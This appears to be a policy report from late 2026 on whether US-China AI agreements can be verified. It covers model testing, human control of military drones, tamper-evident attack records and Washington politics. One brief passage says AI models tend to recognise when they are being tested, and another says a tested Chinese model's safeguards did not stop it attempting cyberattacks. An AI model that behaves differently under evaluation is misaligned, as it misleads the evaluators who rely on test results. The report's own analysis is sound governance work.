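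Evaluators inside a laboratory would pose a greater risk, because they could learn how a company trains its models or copy the weights. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A Chinese evaluator with an employee's access would have similar opportunities. Chinese companies would have the same reason to worry about American evaluators, especially if an intelligence agency helped to choose them.

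### American tests of Chinese models

The US government tests Chinese models partly because it sees them as a threat. CAISI's mandate includes assessing "adversary AI systems" and any "malign foreign influence" that comes from using them. According to Just Security, CAISI has published five reports on Chinese models since January 2025. The table draws on CAISI's publications, including its report on Kimi K2 Thinking, and on Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

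| Chinese model | Main findings |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Behind the best American model on almost every test, most of all in software engineering and cyber tasks |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1; heavy censorship of answers in Chinese |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind the leading American models overall |
| Kimi K3 | Well behind the leading American models in cyberattacks; weak safeguards against misuse |

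The Kimi K3 test shows how access affects results. UK AISI and CAISI published their findings on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the model and before the planned release of its weights. K3's hosting arrangements limited the testers to a selection of cyber tests, so they estimated its overall cyber ability from a single set of 41 tasks. They ran the American models with safeguards switched off to measure their full abilities, which presumably required the developers' help. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. On average, K3 reached step 17 of the simulated network attack and the most capable American models reached step 28.5.

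Beijing has not publicly responded to the K3 test. The commerce ministry issued a statement four days later, on 27 July, but it concerned distillation and sanctions and did not mention the test. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, puts the performance gap at about 3%, the smallest on record. That figure may still be consistent with an eight-month lag, because a small difference in scores can take months to close.

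The choice of test can change which side comes out ahead. In November an Israeli security company, A Security, tested how well seven models could find weaknesses in web applications built for the test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the weaknesses in every run, more than any of the tested models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. The American entrants included cheaper models such as Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the result does not overturn CAISI's findings. But it shows why the two governments would need to agree on the tests before either could use a score against the other.

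Chinese officials also have reason to distrust what Washington would do with the results. The Just Security commentary calls for the US government to test Chinese models to gather evidence for restricting them, and then to "go on offense against China's AI developers". It argues that joint tests with allies would make it harder for Beijing to dismiss the restrictions as protectionism. That is probably true, but tests designed to justify a ban are a poor start for mutual verification because they give Chinese companies no reason to cooperate.

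The tests have not done much to reassure Americans either. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations have consistently placed Chinese models behind American ones, yet many people in Washington still suspect a secret advantage that the tests miss. More tests of released models would not remove that suspicion, because it is mostly about what China has not released.

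### Do open-weight models make testing easier?

Many leading Chinese models have open weights, which anyone can download and run. At a conference in July, Xi Jinping presented China as the world's benefactor of open-source AI, according to Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts*. Open weights make the models much easier to test. American officials do not need China's permission, and there is no risk that they will steal the weights, because developers such as Moonshot and DeepSeek have already released them. Officials can run a model as often as they like on their own computers, where the developer can't watch the test or alter the answers. They can also train the model further to bring out abilities that it did not show at first, which partly makes up for its tendency to recognise tests.

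China has no comparable access to the leading American models, whose weights are secret. A Chinese agency would have to use an American company's online service, and Anthropic, for one, does not offer Claude in China. An agreement that relied on open weights would therefore make it far easier for the United States to check Chinese models than for China to check American ones.

Open weights also limit what anyone can do about a bad test result. A developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded its weights. Users can also change the model, so a test of the original may not apply to the copies in use. Moonshot planned to release the weights of Kimi K3 only 11 days after launching the model. Testers who found a serious danger in that time would have had to persuade the Chinese company to cancel the release.

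American testers may lose this access, since Chinese officials are discussing limits on releases. Lee and Hedlin describe a plan by Z.ai and Concordia AI to sort models into three zones. Developers could publish green models in full. They would release yellow models gradually, with controlled access for vetted researchers, and hold back red models until a review was complete. The yellow zone might suit a first exchange if China included some American testers among the vetted researchers and an American company gave Chinese testers registered accounts in return.

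## Can a promise to keep humans in control of military AI be checked?

American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, and in 2026 that humans should control "major military actions". Neither promise came with a way to check it. Inspectors would struggle to do so, because a drone that waits for a person's approval can look exactly like one that does not. The most developed proposal would check attacks after they happen, which could work for some drones but not for nuclear weapons.

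### The nuclear pledge of November 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) uses the same wording, except with "stressed" instead of "affirmed".

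The American text adds that both leaders wanted to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". China's readout omits this, but the foreign ministry's spokesperson included it in a longer account in Chinese, so both governments have put both points in writing.

Two months earlier, China had declined to endorse a declaration in Seoul that contained much the same nuclear principle, as Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reports. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, cites reports that Washington had been pushing a reluctant Beijing. When reporters asked Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, what had changed, he told them to fill in the gaps themselves. He also said he saw no imminent risk of anyone giving AI control of nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA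 Jake Sullivan* (2024).

The pledge covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the use of AI to interpret radar warnings, choose targets or recommend a launch. If an AI system wrongly showed missiles ten minutes away and a president ordered a counterattack, nobody would have broken the pledge, because a human would have made the decision. Before the Beijing summit in May 2026, Chinese analysts told the South China Morning Post that the two sides might discuss the pledge in more detail. Neither government has published further details.

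### The understanding of November 2026

The second promise rests on what Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November 2026, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks includes it. The Chinese readout, as carried by Global Times, neither confirms nor contradicts Bessent. In it, Xi calls for AI to always remain under human control, but in a sentence about AI safety risks that does not mention military use.

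Bessent also described the promise in three different ways, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and that no major operation "should be launched without a human being involved". A rule about any military decision would cover every shot from an automatic gun defending a ship against missiles. A rule about launching major operations might cover only the order to begin, which would allow drones to choose their own targets for the rest of the war.

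Most of the important words are undefined.

| Term | A loose reading | A strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Involved" | A commander orders the operation | A person approves each target |
| "Military decisions" | Decisions to attack | Also moving forces, ranking targets and hacking networks |
| "Major" | Starting a war | Any attack that could kill someone |
| "Autonomous" | Nobody can stop the system | Nobody approved this particular attack |
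| "Always" | Whenever the radio link works | Even when the enemy is jamming it |

Under the loose readings, neither military would have to change much. The US military's directive on autonomous weapons, as quoted in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020), required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment in the use of force", which is weaker than requiring a person to approve every shot. The Epoch Times reports that in September 2026 the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Nothing Bessent said would clearly rule it out.

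### A drone with an approval step

Suppose either country builds a drone that works like this:

1. The drone's camera finds a vehicle, and its software identifies the vehicle as an enemy missile launcher.
2. The drone sends the picture to an operator.
3. The drone waits for the operator's approval.
4. The drone attacks.

One setting in the software removes steps 2 and 3. In *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, Kallenborn (2025) points out that autonomy may be "just a setting" on a weapon that people otherwise operate remotely. Armies have good reasons to want that setting, because jamming can cut the link to the operator and a few seconds of delay can let the target escape or lead to the loss of the drone.

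Inspectors at the drone's base would see the same airframe, camera and radio whether or not the drone was set to require human approval before attacking. They could ask to read the software, but Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, expects armed forces to find that much too intrusive. A rival might learn from the code how the drone recognises its targets, and so how to fool it. Even if the owner agreed and the software passed, the owner could load a different version soon after the inspectors left. Altmann, a physicist who has studied disarmament since 1985, concludes that nobody can confirm in advance that such a weapon will not attack on its own.

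The drones' behaviour in battle would give some clues. If 300 of them hit 300 vehicles within a minute and the attacker had ten operators, each operator would have had two seconds per target. That would be strong evidence that the approval step was switched off or meaningless. But the attacker could claim to have had 100 operators, with 20 seconds per target, and an outsider could not easily count them.

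Wreckage can also help investigators tell whether a drone acted alone. Kallenborn writes that a drone with no apparent means of receiving commands probably did, while one without a specialised AI chip probably did not. The drone in this example has both a receiver and a chip, so investigators would need its logs or software, but military drones may encrypt these or self-destruct.

The approval step can also fail when the system works as designed. An operator who has accepted 200 correct suggestions may accept the next one without looking, and an inspector could not detect this by reading the drone's code. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless someone defines which decisions must stay in human hands. He added that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions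 so that it can act before its opponents.

### Records made during an attack

Altmann's remedy is to check human control afterwards. He and Mark Gubrud proposed the idea in 2013, and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of researchers, argued for tamper-proof records of this kind in ICRAC's *Working Paper #2* (2018). Altmann's version works as follows:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the commands, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. The weapon separately records when it fired.
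2. Computers at both ends turn these records into short codes (hashes) and add the time.
3. The control station sends its code to the weapon straight after the attack, which shows that the two were in contact.
4. An international organisation collects the codes during inspections or over a secure line.
5. Months later, it asks for the original records of some attacks, picked at random or because they looked suspicious, and checks them against the codes.

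The owner doesn't have to reveal its secrets during the fighting, and if it changed the records later, the codes would expose the change. Altmann thinks the extra cost would be negligible because armed forces already record remote attacks. If the drone in the example had attacked with its approval step off, the owner would have no genuine record of an operator choosing the target before it fired.

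A state could cheat by leaving an attack out of the records or by having an operator press a button that did nothing. Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to study cheating systematically, and that states may refuse to hand over the originals. A bigger limitation for the United States and China is that they are not fighting each other, so Washington could spend years under the system without learning what Chinese drones would do on the first day of a war.

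It would also be unequal in practice, because American forces would for now have far more attacks to account for. The United States has used AI extensively in the war on Iran, the South China Morning Post reports, while China has not fought a major war since 1979.

None of this helps with nuclear weapons, because a check after the launch is too late. Inspectors would have to examine beforehand how an order travels from the leader to the missile crews, who takes over if the leader dies and what happens when communications fail. A rival who learned this might be able to block the order, a particular danger for China because its smaller force already relies on secrecy. Washington would be no more willing to allow such inspections. Trump said in September that he was "not looking to open it up" to China, referring to AI in general, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety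 channel*.

### China's narrow definition

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that already bans blinding lasers. China has sounded more willing than the United States to accept a ban, but the ban it describes would prohibit very little.

In April 2018 the Chinese delegation said it wanted to ban fully autonomous lethal weapons, but stressed that the ban was "limited to use only", according to *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), an essay from CNAS, a Washington think tank. Under such a ban, countries could still have developed and built them. On the same day, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms.

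In a working paper four years later, China (2022) proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. An unacceptable weapon has five characteristics:

- It carries enough explosive or other means to kill.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- It learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond what humans expected.

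The ban covers only weapons that meet all five tests, as the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* explains. The drone in the example would escape the ban even with its approval step switched off, so long as someone could recall it and it attacked only military vehicles. It is hard to see why any army would want a weapon that met all five tests, since it would endanger its owner as much as the enemy. The CNAS essay, which Lawfare also published, warned that such a ban could be symbolic and implicitly legitimise other autonomous weapons.

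China's defence ministry has used much broader language when criticising the United States. In March 2026, responding to reports that the Pentagon wanted unrestricted military use of American companies' AI, its spokesperson Jiang Bin said that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control (China Daily, 2026). If Beijing adopted this as its negotiating position, it would have to drop most of its five tests.

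### Votes in the United Nations

The United States opposes new binding rules and argues that existing law is enough, according to bdnews24 (2026). In October 2026, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and China was one of nine states that abstained. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* quotes a French researcher who calls China's position "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

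The convention's members met in Geneva in the same week as the Shenzhen summit. The United States wanted non-binding guidelines and proposed taking five years to draft them, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. The meeting ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" an instrument within two years. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that experts will recommend whether it should be binding.

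The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. This may be one reason China likes it as a forum. China's *Working paper* (2025) calls it a "crucial platform" for the subject.

### The summits on responsible military AI

A separate series of summits has produced only voluntary texts. Both countries endorsed a general call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. At the Seoul summit in 2024, the United States endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" but China did not.

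At the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, neither the United States nor China signed the declaration, even though it only encouraged countries to share information on their national oversight "where consistent with national security". Its 20 principles also affirmed human responsibility for AI weapons. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, according to The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*. That article also leaves China out of the 2023 endorsement, apparently by mistake. China sent a senior arms control official, Li Chijiang, who explained its concept of "human-centered military artificial intelligence", according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

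### Did either country raise verification?

Neither the United States nor China appears to have proposed a verification system in Geneva or at the summits, or to have formally opposed one. In 2024, Altmann found it striking that verification received so little attention in the debate, given how much it had mattered in earlier arms control.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an American advisory body, judged that arms control of AI weapons is "currently technically unverifiable", as quoted by Altmann. It recommended that the United States look for technical means of changing that. This was advice to the government, not a position in the talks.

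The Geneva draft has moved slightly further from being checkable. An earlier version asked states to ensure that the effects of autonomous weapons were "traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for using them. Negotiators deleted those words, and Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) calls for restoring them. The words might have obliged armies to keep the kind of records that Altmann's scheme needs, though they would have given foreign inspectors no rights. At a consultation early in 2026, one delegation, which Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* does not name, asked for effective oversight of how states develop these weapons.

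### Is an unverifiable promise worth having?

Sullivan defended the 2024 pledge by saying "you need to start somewhere". He thought the long-term danger was that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything. Insisting on verification could also mean a long wait. Uppsala University (2026) counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

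States sometimes keep promises that nobody inspects. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) notes that states generally rely on reciprocity, each complying because it expects the other to respond in kind, and counts the ban on blinding lasers, which has no inspectors, among the successes. A promise also gives each government grounds to question the other's conduct. If a Chinese drone fired on an American ship, Washington could ask whether a person had approved the shot, perhaps through the military crisis communications that the two presidents agreed in September to strengthen. Beijing might lie, but it could not easily call the question illegitimate.

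The same list of successes includes the ban on biological weapons, but the Soviet Union joined that treaty, which has no inspections, and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. Altmann argues that unverified limits can push even honest countries into cheating, because each fears that the other already does. This is a serious problem for drones, because if American commanders expected China to switch off the approval step on the first day of a war, they would want drones that could do the same. GIGA, a German research institute, also objects to voluntary measures, warning that without binding treaties and verification, weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war will become entrenched.

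The arguments for an unverified promise are stronger for nuclear weapons than for drones. Neither president has much to gain from letting software start a nuclear war, so each would probably keep the 2024 pledge even without being sure that the other was keeping it. An army that removes human control from its drones gains speed, which might help it win a battle.

Reciprocity also requires each side to be able to recognise a violation, and Bessent's version of the promise is too vague for that. The two governments could fix this by writing the promise down and agreeing on what "major" and "involved" mean, which would not require them to admit inspectors.

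## Why is verification contested in Washington too?

The United States has not decided whether it wants to verify an AI deal with China. President Trump opposes slowing AI development, some analysts want to limit the talks to technical advice, and others want the government to start preparing for verification now. Hardly any of them have said whether they would let Chinese inspectors into American data centres. Many who favour a deal also want to widen the American lead first, which could make a deal harder to reach.

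### What Trump has said

On 24 September 2026, the main day of his Washington summit with Xi, Trump said of AI that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Two days later he told reporters that the country would not be "putting on brakes" and compared fears about AI to climate change, which he considers a hoax. Explaining why he did not want to work with China on AI, he said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," as quoted in *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

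His remarks in November were less consistent. On 19 November, before meeting Xi in Shenzhen, he told other leaders that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* quotes the word as "robust", not "globalist", which would rule out strong American rules as well as international ones. A day later he announced the "joint guardrails" with Xi. Frudd (2026) reports in The Epoch Times that he also told Fox News both men wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if these would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

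Trump may mean that he rejects international bodies and costly rules but would accept light rules agreed with Xi. He does not appear to have said whether anyone should check that the two countries follow them.

Neither Treasury Secretary Bessent, who leads the AI talks, nor Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has publicly proposed inspections. Bessent said in November that the United States "must stay ahead" and that its best defence against attacks by Chinese models was for American laboratories to remain at the frontier. Lutnick is less hawkish and favours selling American chips to China, according to KJZZ, but the two men's disagreement is about trade.

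### The employees' letter and the senators

The best-known request to prepare for a slowdown came from inside the AI companies. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on 28 July 2026, had more than 1,200 signatures within a day and later passed 1,300. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development, but it did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

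The letter, which the blogger thezvi reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, does not contain the word "verification" or mention China. Some signatories were more specific. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted the capacity for "credible, verifiable international coordination". His colleague Dean Ball thought an arrangement could begin with only the United States and China.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why the companies' own staff turned to the government. The companies might be safer if they all slowed down, but any that slowed down alone would fall behind. Verification could help by showing each company that its rivals had slowed down too. According to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), the laboratories want neutral, government-backed rules for this reason.

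OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. But by one early count, only about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of those in Google's AI division had signed, so the letter is better evidence of senior researchers' views than of most employees' views.

Seventeen Democratic senators went further on 23 September, urging Trump to seek a formal agreement with Xi and to discuss "technological verification of any agreed upon terms", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reports that the senators also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in developing advanced AI. Theirs is one of the clearest calls for verification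 by American politicians, but it was addressed to their own president, and the summit's outcomes did not include verification.

On the same day, Senate Democrats held a news conference to demand tighter controls on chip sales to China. Their leader, Chuck Schumer, accused Trump of "handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race", according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). An American negotiator could pursue both aims, but Chinese officials have repeatedly said they see safety proposals as part of the effort to hold China back.

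American voters might accept a slowdown. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken that month, 55% said it would be good to slow AI development, according to The Standard's *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data center expansion*. The question as reported did not mention China or inspections.

### Should the talks stay modest?

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, an essay for the Brookings Institution, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue that the dialogue should consist of regular meetings, not negotiations. Technical experts would compare how they test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and help with weapons, and how they reduce those dangers. Neither country would owe the other anything or make its own precautions depend on what the other did, so there would be nothing to verify.

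They offer the 2024 pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons as a model, because each president had his own reasons for making it. They think red lines might follow once the two sides have built some trust. They also describe two American views that are more ambitious than their own. The table compares these three views with others.

| Who | What the talks should produce | What someone would have to check |
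|---|---|---|
| MacCarthy and Schonander | A regular exchange of testing and safety methods | Nothing |
| Paul Triolo, industry analyst | A crisis mechanism, with red lines on matters such as AI cyberattacks and model theft | Whether either side had crossed a red line |
| Chris McGuire, former Biden administration official | Some constraints on Chinese AI and modest ones on American AI | Whether both sides kept to the limits |
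| The 17 senators | A formal agreement on standards, and perhaps a mutual pause | Every agreed term |
| IFP | Shared guidelines for managing very rapid AI progress, and preparation for verification | Nothing at first, then any limits the two sides adopt |

IFP recommends, in the 22nd of 23 recommendations in its report on the employees' letter, that the two governments use the dialogue to develop compatible guidelines for managing the risks of automated AI research. The guidelines would build on safety commitments that companies from both countries signed in Seoul in 2024. The governments would also discuss which verification technologies they might use, and whether to check each other directly or through a third party.

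Most of the preparation would happen in the United States. A consortium led by industry and CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, would fund equipment and build a data centre designed for verification. It could also run a contest in which teams sign mock agreements about how they will use their chips. A team could win a prize by breaking its agreement without being caught, or by proving that another team had cheated.

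IFP does not think the evidence justifies a slowdown today. It worries that governments may one day want to limit a few dangerous activities but be able to check only crude limits, such as whether a whole data centre is switched off, so that "pacing" AI development would in effect mean pausing it.

The 2024 Geneva talks, which drifted from AI risks into trade disputes, support MacCarthy and Schonander's view. But IFP has the better argument on timing. Most of the less intrusive equipment is probably years away, so governments that waited for trust before starting work on it could have an agreement and no way to check it. The two approaches are also closer than they look, because engineers from both countries could compare designs for a power meter without promising to install one.

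### The "chips for safety" bargain

In 2024 the Biden administration refused to ease its chip controls in return for stronger Chinese safety commitments. American officials said before the Geneva meeting that their technology policies were not up for negotiation.

Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment, would again reject the bargain because he thinks the United States no longer needs to offer concessions to get China's attention. He notes that the Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that an Anthropic co-founder described the results as similar to his company's. If both governments have their own reasons to prevent AI-assisted attacks, they can discuss how to do so without trading anything. MacCarthy and Schonander also oppose a trade, and McGuire wants export controls kept out of the dialogue.

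The bargain would also be harder for Washington to reverse than for Beijing. Once Chinese companies have the chips, they can use them for years, but Beijing could drop a safety commitment at any time, and Washington might not find out. Washington could release the chips in stages as inspectors confirmed that China was doing its part, but this would require verification that the two countries lack.

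The bargain would also be harder to strike now than in 2024. The United States has already licensed sales of H200 chips without a safety commitment in return, and China has restricted their import. Roll Call reports that H200 sales in China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Washington would therefore probably have to offer newer chips, but Trump said in November that he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would not mind selling it no chips at all.

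However, a bargain that combines a common ceiling on AI capability with access to chips would best address China's fear of being frozen in second place. If Washington will not discuss chips, it has to offer something else or rely on threats.

### American objections to being inspected

The most concrete American objection is that verification could make model weights easier to steal. IFP calls the weights the "crown jewels" and says that AI companies cannot currently stop a well-resourced government from stealing them. Some verification equipment gives attackers new ways into a data centre, so IFP recommends building its verifiable data centre and a highly secure one as separate facilities. RAND estimates that a small secure facility for running models would cost $37–50 million and a larger one $277–345 million.

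This objection is much weaker for a power meter outside the building than for repeating part of a training run. If Chinese hackers can already steal the weights, careful inspections might also add less risk than they would at a well-protected site.

Military work is harder to protect. American officials run classified tests of frontier models, and inspectors might learn what those models can do even if they never saw the weights. The United States rejected the biological weapons protocol in 2001 partly because of a similar fear. That fear would be stronger in buildings where military and commercial secrets may be on the same computers.

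*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, who once handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing. She said that talks gave Washington "visibility into where China is going" and helped it understand Chinese vulnerabilities, and even how to exploit them. She was defending the dialogue to an American audience, but a Chinese official could quote her as a reason to refuse American inspectors. Americans can expect Chinese inspectors to look for the same kinds of information in the United States.

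Many Americans also doubt that China would comply. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes smuggled chips, rented data centres abroad and mass distillation as ways Chinese laboratories have got round American restrictions. This shows that some Chinese companies will evade rules when doing so is profitable, and that Beijing has not stopped them. But China never agreed to those restrictions, so the record is weaker evidence of how it would treat a limit it had accepted. Doubt about Chinese compliance is also an argument for verification. It becomes an argument against a deal only if the available checks are too weak, as most of them currently are.

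Trump, by contrast, does not want to open American AI to China while the United States is ahead, an objection that better equipment would not remove.

### Would a larger lead make restraint easier?

Anthropic and IFP want to tighten controls on China before, or alongside, any serious cooperation. They argue that a close race pushes companies to release models without proper precautions and makes governments afraid to regulate. A longer lead, they say, would give Americans time to be careful and Washington more influence over Beijing.

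IFP estimates that the United States currently leads by about eight months. It thinks stricter controls on chips and chipmaking machines would add several months, and it cites an industry estimate that stopping distillation would add about seven. In the best case, the lead might exceed two years. Anthropic's target is a lead of 12 to 24 months. The company cites a projection that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

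A longer lead would give American companies more time to slow down before Chinese companies caught up. If American companies halved their pace and Chinese companies kept theirs, an eight-month lead would last 16 months and a 24-month lead would last four years.

Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, doubts that Americans would ever use the time this way. On a visit to Washington, she heard several people say that a bigger lead would make them more comfortable with pacing. She asked how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She argues in a December 2026 essay that the obstacle is more psychological than technical.

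Her evidence is that the lower test scores of Chinese models have done little to calm people, because Americans who oppose slowing down point to some other Chinese advantage instead:

- **Researchers:** Some prominent scientists have returned to China. But of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.
- **Electricity:** China generates about twice as much as the United States. Industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and spare power cannot replace the advanced chips that China lacks.
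- **Data:** People assume that China's surveillance gives its companies more to train on. Qian replies that laboratories in both countries learn mostly from the same internet, where Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of the content.

She concludes that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI.

Anthropic and IFP give numerical estimates of the lead the United States could achieve, but neither commits to supporting a slowdown once the lead reaches a certain length. Trump's remarks also fit Qian's argument. In September, Trump said the country was leading "by a lot" and treated this as a reason not to slow down or cooperate.

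At least one company, however, has been willing to give up a little of the present lead. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights. Qian also cannot show that a two-year lead would change nobody's mind, since the United States has not had one in the period she describes. Supporters of tighter controls could answer her by saying in advance what lead would be enough and what they would do once they had it.

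A longer lead might not bring verification closer, even if it did make Americans more cautious. American companies could slow down without an agreement and still stay ahead, as long as US intelligence agencies knew roughly how far behind the Chinese were. A mutual limit needs China's consent, and Beijing is less likely to accept one that preserves a wider gap. American companies would also have more secrets to lose to inspectors.

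The strongest reply is that a lead gives Washington leverage, but leverage is useful only if Washington will trade some of it away or can make threats that work. Most of those who want a longer lead do not want to trade chips for safety. IFP also warns that the lead is fragile, because thieves could erase it by copying one set of weights and because the computing power needed to reach a given capability may be falling at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes all of America's computing power to train today would take a tenth of it in a year, which is roughly as much as IFP thinks China has now.

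### What Congress would have to accept

No American law gives foreign inspectors a right to enter an AI company's premises. Only the president can negotiate an agreement that would grant one. He could submit it to the Senate as a treaty, which would need the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting, or to both houses of Congress, where ordinary majorities could approve it.

Congress would also need to pass a law letting the inspectors in. The nearest precedent is the 1998 law on chemical weapons inspections, which lets American officials seek a search warrant if a company refuses entry. A similar law for AI would also have to exempt inspectors from export controls like those that cut off foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models in June.

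Congress would probably let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, as the 1998 law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention does. China could then claim the same right, and each government could keep inspectors out of the data centres that worried the other most.

The technology industry might resist even milder measures. In September a trade group whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google asked congressional leaders to drop the bill on tracking exported chips. In a letter quoted by Roll Call, the group warned against "merely creating the impression of deepening U.S. government control over American technology", because foreign customers might stop trusting American products. Chinese regulators had expressed similar distrust of Nvidia a year earlier.

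None of the bills pending in early December 2026 appears to provide for foreign inspectors. Tam's *United States*, a legal summary for businesses, describes bipartisan proposals for independent audits, incident reports, tests before release and powers to shut down dangerous systems. All of these concern American oversight of American companies. For example, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require audits of large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Their earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, also covered standards for international cooperation, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) notes, but countries can cooperate on standards without admitting each other's inspectors.

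Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). An American ban would not bind China. Any bill that has not passed before the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Domestic audits could still help prepare for an agreement with China. If American law required companies to admit independent evaluators, Washington could offer China an arrangement that American companies already followed. Amodei proposed such a requirement on 30 November, with government agencies or licensed outsiders running the tests. But Wiblin writes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that strong federal rules would probably have to survive a presidential veto, and that Congress does not yet have the votes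 to override one.

California, whose legislature returns on 7 December, may act sooner. Its governor has recommended ongoing oversight of the major AI companies by independent evaluators, and legal authority to cap the computing power a company uses to have AI do AI research. A state cannot make a treaty with China, but to enforce that cap California would have to find out what a company's chips were doing, which is much the same technical problem Washington and Beijing would face.

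## Could smaller steps agreed by experts lead to inspection?

Chinese scientists have endorsed more verification than their government has, including methods for states to check each other's claims. Their joint statements with Western colleagues are not binding, and none appears to call for foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres. Small technical steps have led to inspection before, but mainly where governments had already agreed on a rule and inspectors could check compliance with it.

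### What Chinese scientists have signed

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have brought senior Chinese and Western scientists together five times since October 2023. Two of the four founders, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, work at Tsinghua University. Yao is a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and Zhang is a former president of the internet company Baidu.

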